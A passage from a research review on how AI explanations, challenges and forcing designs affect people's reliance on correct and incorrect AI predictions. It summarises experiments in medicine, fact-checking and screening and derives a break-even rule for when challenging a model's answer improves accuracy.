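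The researchers expected agreement with the model to rise with the persuasiveness of the text, but only the neutral explanations raised it significantly. Agreement was lower with the extremely persuasive ones, perhaps because people didn't find them convincing. Average accuracy was about the same in every group. Acceptance of wrong predictions rose at least as much as acceptance of right ones, but this finding comes from an unplanned analysis, so other experiments need to confirm it. If it holds, designers can't avoid the problem just by choosing a neutral tone.

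*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, reports a field experiment with real competition entries. MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose, had received the entries for a challenge on health equity. According to a summary by the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 experts and 156 community screeners evaluated 48 entries. Some worked alone, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail each entry, and some saw the recommendation with a rationale.

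The team's working paper from August 2025 covers 3,002 decisions. Screeners with AI help were 19 percentage points more likely to agree with the recommendations, and the effect was strongest when GPT-4 advised rejection. The 19-point difference doesn't isolate the effect of the rationale. Screeners did comply more when they saw a rationale, but their decisions were no better than when they saw only the recommendation. The researchers judged quality by comparing the decisions with in-depth expert evaluations.

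Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a newer version of the paper that deals with errors more directly. It reports that rationales led screeners to disproportionately follow GPT-4's advice to reject entries, "substantially increasing false negatives", meaning rejections of entries that the expert panel would have let through. Rationales also suppressed "productive overrides", in which a screener correctly refuses to follow a bad recommendation. The 2025 paper reports that both kinds of AI help led to better decisions than unaided screening, but the newer version reports that only the bare recommendation did.

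GPT-4's rejections may have been especially persuasive because they listed the criteria an entry had failed, and it is easy to agree that an early-stage project has a weakness. Lane and colleagues also found that screeners were more likely to follow rationales that were persuasive and consistent across the judging criteria. Screeners seem to have used coherence as a shortcut for judging quality. However, an expert panel's opinion is a less certain standard than a biopsy, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable disagreements about which projects deserved a chance.

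### Five diagnoses or one line of reasoning

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared several formats of explanation in an experiment with 101 American radiologists, who had 13.6 years of experience on average. Each radiologist received 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, with a short description and at least one scan per case, and typed in a diagnosis for each. Three groups also received advice from GPT-4, each in a different format.

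| GPT-4's advice | How often the advice was right | Radiologists' gain over working without it (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 |
| Five diagnoses, most likely first, with a reason for each | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 |

Only the last gain was statistically significant.

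When GPT-4 was wrong, a list of several diagnoses seems to have protected radiologists least, though supporters of giving evidence for several options might expect it to protect them best. *Medizinische Diagnosen*, a press release from LMU München, one of the universities involved, reports that participants followed faulty suggestions more often when these came as a list, while step-by-step reasoning helped them notice errors. The press release suggests that a list of several diagnoses can seem to cover everything, so doctors think less about what else might be wrong.

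One of the cases shows how this could happen. A woman who had been blind in one eye for years had a mass behind it and tumours in her liver, caused by a melanoma of the eye that had spread. GPT-4 suggested five diagnoses, with reasons for or against each: metastatic carcinoma, lymphoma, an inflammatory condition of the eye socket, sarcoma and sarcoidosis. Melanoma wasn't on the list, but the step-by-step explanation for the same patient arrived at it.

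The list ranked the diagnoses and called the first one the best fit, and a radiologist who suspected melanoma could not ask for the evidence on that diagnosis, so the study did not test Miller's evaluative AI. But it suggests that naming alternatives isn't enough to make people look beyond the system's answer.

The advantage of step-by-step reasoning is also less certain than it looks. Asking GPT-4 to reason in steps changed its diagnoses as well as its explanations. With that format it was right in 16 of the 20 cases, while the first diagnosis on the list was right in 13, so some radiologists may have done better because they received better advice. The shortest format sometimes included reasons, so no format consistently gave a prediction without an explanation. The shortest format's disadvantage compared with step-by-step reasoning was also no longer significant once Spitzer and colleagues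 adjusted for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics (p = 0.081).

### Two studies that found no harm

Supporting explanations did not significantly raise acceptance of wrong verdicts in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 208 people saw a system's verdicts on eight claims, such as that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. Half of the verdicts were wrong. For each claim, participants chose to use the verdict or do more research.

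Everyone saw the system's certainty score and could open the two documents behind its verdict. One group also read an explanation of the verdict that quoted or summarised the documents. A second group read about passages that made the system more or less certain, including places where the documents conflicted with the claim. The third group's explanation only repeated the verdict and the certainty score.

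| | Explanation of the verdict | Explanation of the uncertainty | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts used | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
| Right verdicts used | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| People who opened all the documents | 57% | 55% | 83% |

The differences in the first two rows could be due to chance. Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations needn't cause overreliance when people have access to the evidence. But each group made only about 280 decisions about wrong verdicts, so the results are compatible with a real increase of ten points. The extra harm that Xu and colleagues found was smaller than that, so the two experiments don't contradict each other.

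The last row shows that explanations did replace some of the reading. This apparently did little harm, perhaps because the explanation showed people which passage mattered and one document was often enough. Some participants said a mismatch between the explanation and the documents helped them understand how the system had reached its prediction.

Participants could also reject a verdict without finding the right answer themselves. Lay people looking at a mole had to choose between "benign" and "melanoma", but a dermatologist can order a biopsy, which is more like choosing to do more research.

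Older experiments found that supporting explanations can reduce overreliance. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five experiments in which 731 people looked for the exits of mazes with help from a simulated AI. When the mazes were hard, people who saw an explanation of the AI's answer accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the answer. A route through a maze is an unusually good explanation, because following a route takes much less effort than finding one.

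### Explanations that are themselves wrong

In the maze experiments, an explanation of a wrong answer could reveal the error, so it's important to separate the quality of an explanation from the quality of the prediction. In *Imperfections of XAI*, Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025) call an explanation incorrect if it doesn't fit the predicted class. For instance, a system might correctly identify a bird but describe the markings of another species.

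Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues had 136 people identify birds, first alone and then with an AI's advice and an explanation. Some people read explanations in words and others saw example pictures, and everyone received both correct and incorrect ones. Incorrect explanations affected how people relied on the advice and how well they did with its help. The researchers also propose a measure, "deception of reliance", for how much an incorrect explanation misleads people compared with a correct one.

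Cabitza and colleagues (2024) studied a similar mismatch in *Explanations Considered Harmful*, where people solving logic puzzles received correct advice with misleading explanations. They found that these explanations could lead people to misjudge the advice, so a bad explanation can do harm even when the prediction is correct.

An explanation that doesn't fit a wrong prediction could be useful. If a system calls a bird a crow but describes a red breast, the contradiction may be the only visible sign of a mistake. A language model asked to justify "crow" would probably mention black feathers instead, which would remove that sign. But people don't always react to bad explanations, as Chu and colleagues found with their faulty maps of faces.

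### What might account for the differences

The table brings together the results on wrong predictions.

| Study | Users | Comparison | Effect on wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, first experiment | 623 lay people | Written explanation against bare prediction | Accuracy fell by 21.1 points, against 14.6 |
| Xu and colleagues, second experiment | 153 primary care physicians | Four kinds of help against none | No detectable effect on accuracy, which was already very low |
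| *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* | 320 lay people | Written explanations against bare prediction | Acceptance rose, in an unplanned analysis |
| Lane and colleagues | 228 screeners, including 72 experts | Recommendation with and without a rationale | More wrong rejections, according to the newer version |
| Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues | 101 radiologists | Three formats of advice | Radiologists followed wrong advice more often when it came as a list |
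| Warren and colleagues | 208 lay people | Explanation of the verdict against none, with documents available | 39.5% accepted, against 35.5% (not significant) |
| Vasconcelos and colleagues | 731 lay people | Explained answer against bare answer | Acceptance fell in hard mazes |

Most of these results suggest that supporting explanations do some harm, but the harm isn't inevitable. The studies differ in how easily users could check the explanation, how much they knew, and whether they had answered before seeing the model's prediction.

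### How easily users can check the explanation

Vasconcelos and colleagues see overreliance partly as a choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain. In a simplified form, a user will check an answer when

e · s · L > c

where e is how likely she thinks it is that the answer is wrong, s is the chance that a check would reveal the error, L is what the error would cost her, and c is the effort of checking. Suppose she thinks that one answer in six is wrong and that a check would reveal half of all errors. Checking is then worthwhile only if an error would cost her more than 12 times the effort.

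An explanation can make a reader more or less likely to check a prediction. A good one makes checking easier and errors easier to find. But a fluent one may also convince her that the prediction is probably right, which gives her less reason to check it. This could explain why explanations reduce acceptance of wrong predictions in some experiments and increase it in others.

The maze experiments provide the most direct support because they varied both effort and reward within a single kind of task. People relied on wrong answers more when the explanation was hard to use and less when they could earn more for a correct answer.

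Most of the other results also fit this account. In the fact-checking experiment, people could open the documents with one click and knew from the explanation what to look for. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning could compare each claim with the scan. In Cohen and colleagues' LSAT experiment, readers could test ChatGPT-5's arguments against the question.

Where explanations did harm, users often could not have verified the prediction. A person's age and education don't determine her income, so an explanation that cites them can be accurate and reasonable even when the prediction is wrong. Similarly, nobody can check in a few minutes whether an untested health project will succeed. Screeners could at least compare the rationale with the submission, but Lane and colleagues write in the newer version of their paper that persuasive text took the place of independent verification. The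 2025 version adds that the screeners were under a high mental load, which would have made checking harder.

This account fits the lay people who judged moles less well. They had the photograph and could see within seconds whether the two halves of a mole matched. But they probably didn't know how much asymmetry is normal, so seeing some confirmed what the explanation had told them. An explanation can therefore be easy to compare with the evidence but still hard to judge. The similar photographs had the same weakness. Xu and colleagues suggest using such photographs with the public because they encourage active comparison, yet accuracy on wrong predictions fell slightly more with them than with the bare prediction.

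### How much the user knows

Xu and colleagues attribute the difference between their groups to expertise. They argue that lay people use an explanation to form a belief, while physicians use it to test a hypothesis they already have. A dermatologist who reads "the outline is nearly symmetrical" knows that some melanomas are symmetrical too, and can look for other signs.

The two groups did different tasks, so the researchers also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. They called anyone who was right only when the classifier was right "deferential". After adjustment for other differences, the share of deferential people was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians (p = 0.037). It was also higher among people who knew less about skin disease.

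This comparison accounts for the difference in difficulty, but not for low accuracy. Someone who doesn't recognise a disease will usually miss it when the classifier is wrong, whether or not she copies the wrong answer, so she will often count as deferential just because she lacks knowledge. The same problem affects the finding that deferential lay people were less accurate without help (65.8%, against 72.5% for the others). A better test would show the same wrong predictions to lay people, students and dermatologists, and record how often each group gave the model's wrong diagnosis, not just how often they were wrong.

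Still, the people who most need help may also be the easiest to mislead. They gain the most from following a good classifier, and they have the least knowledge for recognising its errors. Deferring to it may even be sensible for them on average, since it was right more often than they were.

Expertise doesn't fully protect people either. The radiologists had years of experience and still followed wrong suggestions more often when GPT-4 presented them as a list. If the format affected them, they weren't relying only on their own knowledge. The experts who screened projects for MIT Solve may have had a different problem, since people who know a field well can't necessarily tell which early ideas will work.

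*Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024) reports that experts in a factory had a median error rate one fifth as high with explainable AI as with unexplained AI. The study compares all decisions together, however, so the fall in total errors doesn't show that people accepted fewer wrong predictions. They may mainly have stopped rejecting right ones. Still, unlike the lay people in the melanoma experiment, people who inspect products for a living have enough experience to judge whether the feature an explanation points to is really a defect.

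So expertise and ease of checking are probably not separate causes. Anyone can check a route through a maze, but checking whether an "irregular border" matters requires knowing what moles normally look like. The same explanation could help a dermatologist, but not a patient, to catch an error, even if both looked equally carefully.

### Whether the user answered first

A wrong prediction might also do less harm if the user has already made a decision. Xu and colleagues tested this by varying the order. In half of their design, people answered before seeing the model's prediction and then reconsidered. In the other half, people saw the prediction first, but it was hidden while they gave their final answer. Everyone therefore made two decisions about each photograph, so differences between the groups couldn't come from only one group having a second look.

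The order had no detectable effect on final accuracy for either lay people or physicians. Among lay people, the share who were deferential was an average of 8.4 points higher when the prediction came first, but this could be due to chance. Among physicians who read written explanations, the share was 19 points higher. Xu and colleagues see this as a sign that an early explanation can mislead even experts, and they recommend having clinicians commit to a diagnosis first. They make a stronger claim in the abstract, that showing the AI's answer first led to worse outcomes in both groups when the AI was wrong, but the detailed results give it only limited support.

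Answering first didn't prevent the harm to lay people. In the melanoma experiment, the drops in accuracy appear to come from participants who answered first, because the paper describes the earlier round as the one without AI. Many of them still abandoned a correct answer after reading why it was supposedly wrong. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment with exercises, making people choose first didn't reduce overreliance either.

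Whether people see the prediction before deciding also does not explain the differences between studies. Participants in the fact-checking experiment saw the verdict before deciding, but they had a convenient way to check it, and explanations did not significantly increase their use of wrong verdicts.

Asking for an answer first may be more useful in a system that responds to disagreement, like the one Miller suggested. Xu and colleagues propose a system that gives clinicians a short rationale in routine cases, but shows them similar cases or conflicting features when their first diagnosis differs from the model's. They didn't test it. Their system would show the dermatologist the extra evidence before she gave up a correct diagnosis of melanoma, but if her first diagnosis was "benign", like the classifier's, she would get only the short rationale.

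## What do users lose when correct predictions are challenged?

When a model wrongly predicts "benign", evidence against the prediction could stop a dermatologist from giving up a correct diagnosis of melanoma. But the same kind of evidence could push her into a needless biopsy when the prediction is right. Because the software can't distinguish these cases, a challenge is worthwhile only if the errors it prevents outweigh the correct decisions it overturns. A more accurate model is right more often, so challenging its predictions puts more correct decisions at risk.

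### The break-even rule

For a two-class task, the earlier inequality for challenges can be written as a ratio. Let p now be the probability that the model is right. Users accept a share r of the model's right answers and a share o of its wrong ones. With two classes, anyone who rejects a wrong answer ends up with the right one, so

team accuracy = p · r + (1 − p) · (1 − o)

If a challenge lowers r by Δr, accuracy falls by p · Δr. If it also lowers o by Δo, accuracy rises by (1 − p) · Δo. The challenge therefore improves decisions only when

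Δo / Δr > p / (1 − p)

The right-hand side is the number of right answers the model gives for each wrong one.

| Model's accuracy | Fall in acceptance of wrong answers needed for each point lost on right ones |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 point |
| 60% | 1.5 points |
| 75% | 3 points |
| 87% | 6.7 points |
| 95% | 19 points |

In Reingold and colleagues' study of hotel reviews, dissent reduced overreliance without significantly changing accuracy, but the model was right about only 60% of the reviews they had chosen. If, for illustration, acceptance of wrong predictions fell by 15 points and accuracy stayed exactly level, acceptance of right predictions must have fallen by 10 points, because 0.4 × 15 = 0.6 × 10. On the full set of reviews, the model was right 87% of the time. If people behaved the same way there, they would gain about 2 points of accuracy by catching errors and lose 8.7 by rejecting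 right answers, a net drop of about 6.8 points.

The required ratio depends on the model's accuracy on the inputs where a challenge appears. In one of Reingold and colleagues' tests, the model was about 88% accurate on all reviews but only about 45% accurate on those where an independently trained second model disagreed. The required ratio is therefore about 0.8 if the system shows dissent only for the disputed reviews, but 7.3 if it forces a dissent for every review. The same explanation could help users when shown only for disputed reviews and harm them when shown for all.

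With more than two classes, the required ratio is higher because users who reject a wrong answer may not find the right one. If only half of them do, the ratio doubles.

### When one mistake is worse than the other

The rule so far treats all mistakes as equally bad. Let M be the harm of a missed melanoma and B the harm of a needless biopsy. When the classifier predicts "benign", accepting a wrong answer means missing a melanoma, and rejecting a right one means a needless biopsy. A challenge to "benign" then reduces harm if

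Δo / Δr > [p / (1 − p)] · (B / M)

where p is the share of "benign" predictions that are right. For "melanoma" predictions the two harms change places, so the last factor becomes M / B.

Suppose 95% of "benign" predictions and 60% of "melanoma" predictions are right, and a missed melanoma is 20 times as harmful as a needless biopsy. These figures are invented, and a clinic would have to choose its own. A challenge to "benign" then needs a ratio of 0.95, while a challenge to "melanoma" needs a ratio of 30. The software should therefore challenge "benign" much more readily than "melanoma", even though its "melanoma" predictions are wrong eight times as often.

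A required ratio below 1 means that a challenge would reduce harm even if it made people reject right and wrong answers equally often, but the system could do better by changing its recommendation. If dermatologists left 100 of these "benign" moles alone, they would miss five melanomas, which is as harmful as 100 needless biopsies, whereas if they biopsied all 100, they would do only 95 needless biopsies. The software should therefore recommend a biopsy. When it already recommends the less harmful option on average, a challenge helps only if it makes users reject wrong answers more often than right ones.

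### What experiments have measured

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, measured the effects of explanations separately for the model's right and wrong answers. They asked 80 people recruited online to judge whether claims were true. The claims came from a game in which players use Wikipedia to write statements meant to fool other players. For each claim, ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, received ten relevant Wikipedia paragraphs and explained whether the claim was true. Its answer was right for 78% of the claims. One group saw this explanation. Another group saw two ChatGPT explanations, one of why the claim was true and one of why it was false, but not ChatGPT's own answer.

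| What people saw | Their accuracy when ChatGPT's answer was right | Their accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's answer and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Passages, answer and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Compared with the single explanation, the two-sided version lowered people's agreement with ChatGPT's right answers by 14 points and with its wrong answers by 21. The drop on wrong answers was therefore 1.5 times the drop on right ones, but because ChatGPT was right 78% of the time, it had to be more than 3.5 times as large to improve overall accuracy. The figures imply that overall accuracy was about 76% with the single explanation and 69% with both sides. With the same drops in agreement, the two versions would have led to equal accuracy if ChatGPT had been right 60% of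 the time.

Some of this loss probably came from hiding ChatGPT's answer. People who saw both sides had to decide which was right, and in 42% of their comments they said they compared how convincing the two explanations were. This method worked poorly when ChatGPT invented evidence. ChatGPT supported the false claim that Joe Torre had the third most wins of any baseball manager by simply stating that he ranked third, while he was fifth in the opposing explanation.

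In 27% of the comments, people said both explanations had led to the same answer. For example, ChatGPT was supposed to defend the false claim that the only verified original sled from *Citizen Kane* had sold for over $100,000, but both of its explanations acknowledged that there was more than one sled. A more capable model may leave fewer clues when it argues for a wrong answer, so the result could overstate how well two-sided explanations would work today. Even with these clues, two-sided explanations were no better than the Wikipedia passages. Each group had only 16 people, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

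*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested a milder form of challenge. Its 240 participants judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1 had assessed each car three times, once from the photographs, once from data such as mileage and age, and once from both. Everyone saw the combined assessment, and half of the participants also saw the other two. For half of the cars, the photographs and the data led to opposite answers, so one of the separate assessments contradicted the combined one. Some participants also read the reasons for each assessment.

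| | Right advice accepted, combined advice only | Right advice accepted, with separate assessments | Wrong advice overridden, combined advice only | Wrong advice overridden, with separate assessments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs and data agreed | 70.8% | 80.0% | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Photographs and data disagreed | 68.8% | 69.4% | 46.2% | 46.7% |

Visible disagreement didn't lead people to give up right answers, but it didn't help them catch errors either. They had no good reason to react to it, because the researchers had chosen the cars so that the combined advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed. In a real system, disagreement might signal an error, and people who learned this from experience might use it. Visible agreement was equally uninformative, yet it made people accept more advice, both correct and incorrect.

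The paper suggests showing the separate assessments only when they disagree. People would then miss fewer errors when the assessments agree, but they would also accept fewer correct predictions. The second effect would be larger, because showing the assessments raised accuracy on those cars by 3.8 points.

The break-even rule also explains why accuracy rose when people became less critical. People who saw all three assessments with explanations accepted more right advice than people who saw only the combined advice (77.4% vs. 67.8%), but also more wrong advice (64.6% vs. 56.2%). When advice is 75% accurate, accepting more of it improves accuracy as long as acceptance rises less than three times as much for wrong advice as for right advice. Here it rose slightly less for wrong advice than for right advice, and overall accuracy went from 61.8% to 66.9%. A challenge that reversed these changes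 would lower accuracy by about five points, although people would catch more errors.

### Time, effort and liking

Users also lose time when they examine evidence. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, people took 2.5 minutes per claim with the Wikipedia passages and 1.0 minute with ChatGPT's explanation, and their overall accuracy was about the same. People who had both took 2.7 minutes.

Cognitive forcing demands this effort directly. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, analysed the choices of 199 people who were trying to make meals lower in carbohydrates. For each photograph, participants picked the ingredient to remove and a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI recognised the ingredient with the most carbohydrates 75% of the time. Two ordinary designs showed its suggestion and explanation at once. Three others were meant to make people think first:

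- People had to click a button to see the suggestion.
- People chose an answer, then saw the suggestion and could change their minds.
- People waited 30 seconds for the suggestion to appear.

When the AI was wrong about which ingredient to remove, people followed it 64% of the time with the ordinary designs and 48% with the forcing designs. They found the right ingredient 8% of the time with the ordinary designs and 27% with the forcing designs, both well below the 49% without AI. Across all meals, people did about equally well with the two kinds of design (56% and 57%).

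These averages also imply that people's accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right, because overall accuracy stayed so close. For the whole decision, including the replacement, accuracy fell by about the same amount when the AI was right but rose only 6 points when it was wrong. The forcing designs therefore prevented many errors without making people noticeably better at the task.

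People found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale) but no more mentally demanding. On average, they trusted and liked these designs slightly less, though the difference could be due to chance. People caught the most errors with the designs they liked and trusted least. Those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most from forcing, but they were also the ones who clearly disliked it. A clinic that chose its software based on users' preferences might well reject the version that helped them catch errors.

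Later experiments suggest that the kind of thinking matters more than the amount. In Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), *Engaging with AI*, 108 people planned meals for diabetes with an AI's help. Questions that prompted them to reflect on the AI's suggestion did not significantly improve their accuracy, and neither did asking them to rate their own confidence. But with only 18 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

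*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) found larger differences between types of question. In the experiment, 214 people reviewed an AI's plan for a piece of writing before seeing the AI's draft. Some looked for hidden assumptions in the plan, some considered what would happen if one step changed, and some did both. Looking for assumptions reduced overreliance the most and didn't increase mental effort. Doing both didn't help further and may have done harm. Users still thought the question about changing a step was more helpful, so their preferences were again a poor guide to which question reduced overreliance most.

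An explanation can mention another possible answer without making people doubt a correct prediction. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) tested counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to change for the model to give a different answer. For example, a bank's system might say that it would have approved a smaller loan. The 288 participants found these explanations harder to understand than other kinds, but their overall accuracy improved with them. When the AI was right, people relied on it more and needed less mental effort. A counterfactual explanation doesn't argue that the other answer is correct, which may be why it didn't make people doubt correct predictions.

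### Better judgment or just more doubt

A challenge can reduce overreliance by helping people recognise wrong answers or by making them distrust all answers. They accept a smaller share of wrong answers in both cases, so overreliance alone can't show which has happened.

Signal detection theory can separate better judgment from distrust. Benk and Miller applied it to the word puzzles themselves, but their formulas also work for the AI's answers if r replaces the share of real themes found and o replaces the share of absent themes reported. Better judgment then raises the sensitivity, and distrust raises the threshold.

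The values in the table are calculated from the average results of each experiment, so they are approximate. For the group that saw explanations for and against, "accepted" means that people chose the same answer as ChatGPT without seeing ChatGPT's choice.

| Experiment and display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Sensitivity | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues, single explanation | 87% | 65% | 0.74 | −0.76 |
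| Si and colleagues, explanations for and against | 73% | 44% | 0.76 | −0.23 |
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, combined advice only | 68% | 56% | 0.31 | −0.31 |
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, all assessments and explanations | 77% | 65% | 0.38 | −0.56 |
| *To Trust or to Think*, ordinary designs | about 72% | 64% | 0.22 | −0.47 |
| *To Trust or to Think*, forcing designs | about 67% | 48% | 0.49 | −0.20 |

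Seeing arguments for both sides made people much less likely to agree with ChatGPT but hardly any better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The forcing designs may have improved people's judgment as well as making them more cautious, but this is less certain because how often people accepted right answers is an estimate, and a small change in it would shrink the difference.

When sensitivity is this low, being selective about which answers to accept rarely helps much. Suppose a model is right 78% of the time and a user's sensitivity is 0.75. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad and the usual bell-curve assumptions hold, she would do best by accepting about 98% of the right answers and 91% of the wrong ones. Even then, she would be less than one percentage point more accurate than if she accepted everything. Any challenge that only made her more suspicious would lower her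 accuracy.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) expresses the same distinction as two kinds of loss. It compares people's results with those of an ideal decision-maker who faces the same task. One loss comes from following the AI too often or too seldom, and the other from failing to recognize when to follow it. If a challenge reduces only the first kind, it could often be replaced by something simpler, such as telling people how accurate the model is.

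Researchers can also record people's answers before they see the AI's. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes two measures that use these initial answers. Relative AI reliance is how often people who start out wrong switch to the AI's right answer. Relative self-reliance is how often people who start out right keep their answer when the AI is wrong. A challenge that improves judgment should raise at least one of these without lowering the other, while one that only creates distrust should raise self-reliance and lower AI reliance.

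*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on these measures, combining ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions on subjects such as skin cancer, fake videos and online reviews. On average, people who started out wrong adopted the AI's right answer only 34% of the time, and people who started out right kept their answer 80% of the time. People missed out on a right answer from the AI in about 14% of all cases and gave up their own right answer for a wrong one in less than 3%. Challenges could therefore prevent harmful switches in less than 3% of cases. They might also help when the person and the AI both start out wrong, which happened in roughly another 10% of cases.

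People don't always resist advice this strongly. When Chen and colleagues showed participants the AI's suggestion without an explanation, 42% of those who were initially wrong switched to a right answer when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, 46% of those who were initially right switched to a wrong answer. These participants were much more willing to change their minds, but they did so about as often when the AI was wrong as when it was right. A challenge could therefore prevent more errors among them, but only if it helped them recognise those errors.

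Berger and colleagues propose avoiding the problem by not showing people the AI's advice. One person and the AI judge each case separately. If their answers match, that answer stands. Otherwise, a second person who hasn't seen the advice decides. In calculations from the existing decisions, this procedure was more accurate in all ten datasets than giving people advice, by 4.5 percentage points on average. It needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

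The second person wasn't much better at telling when the AI was right, with a sensitivity of about 0.48 on disputed cases compared with 0.43 for people who received advice. But she sided with the AI more often, which helped because the AI was right 77% of the time. When the AI was wrong, the procedure did about 12 points worse. It still found more of the positive cases in every dataset, including two in which dermatologists judged possible skin cancers.

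The success of the second-opinion procedure depended on how good people were at the task. In the dataset with explanations for dermatologists, the explanations added nothing to plain advice, while the second opinion raised accuracy by 3 points. On fake hotel reviews, the procedure did worse than three kinds of explained advice because the person who settled disagreements performed close to chance. Challenging the model's predictions has the same weakness, since a user who rejects the model's answer usually has only her own judgment to rely on.
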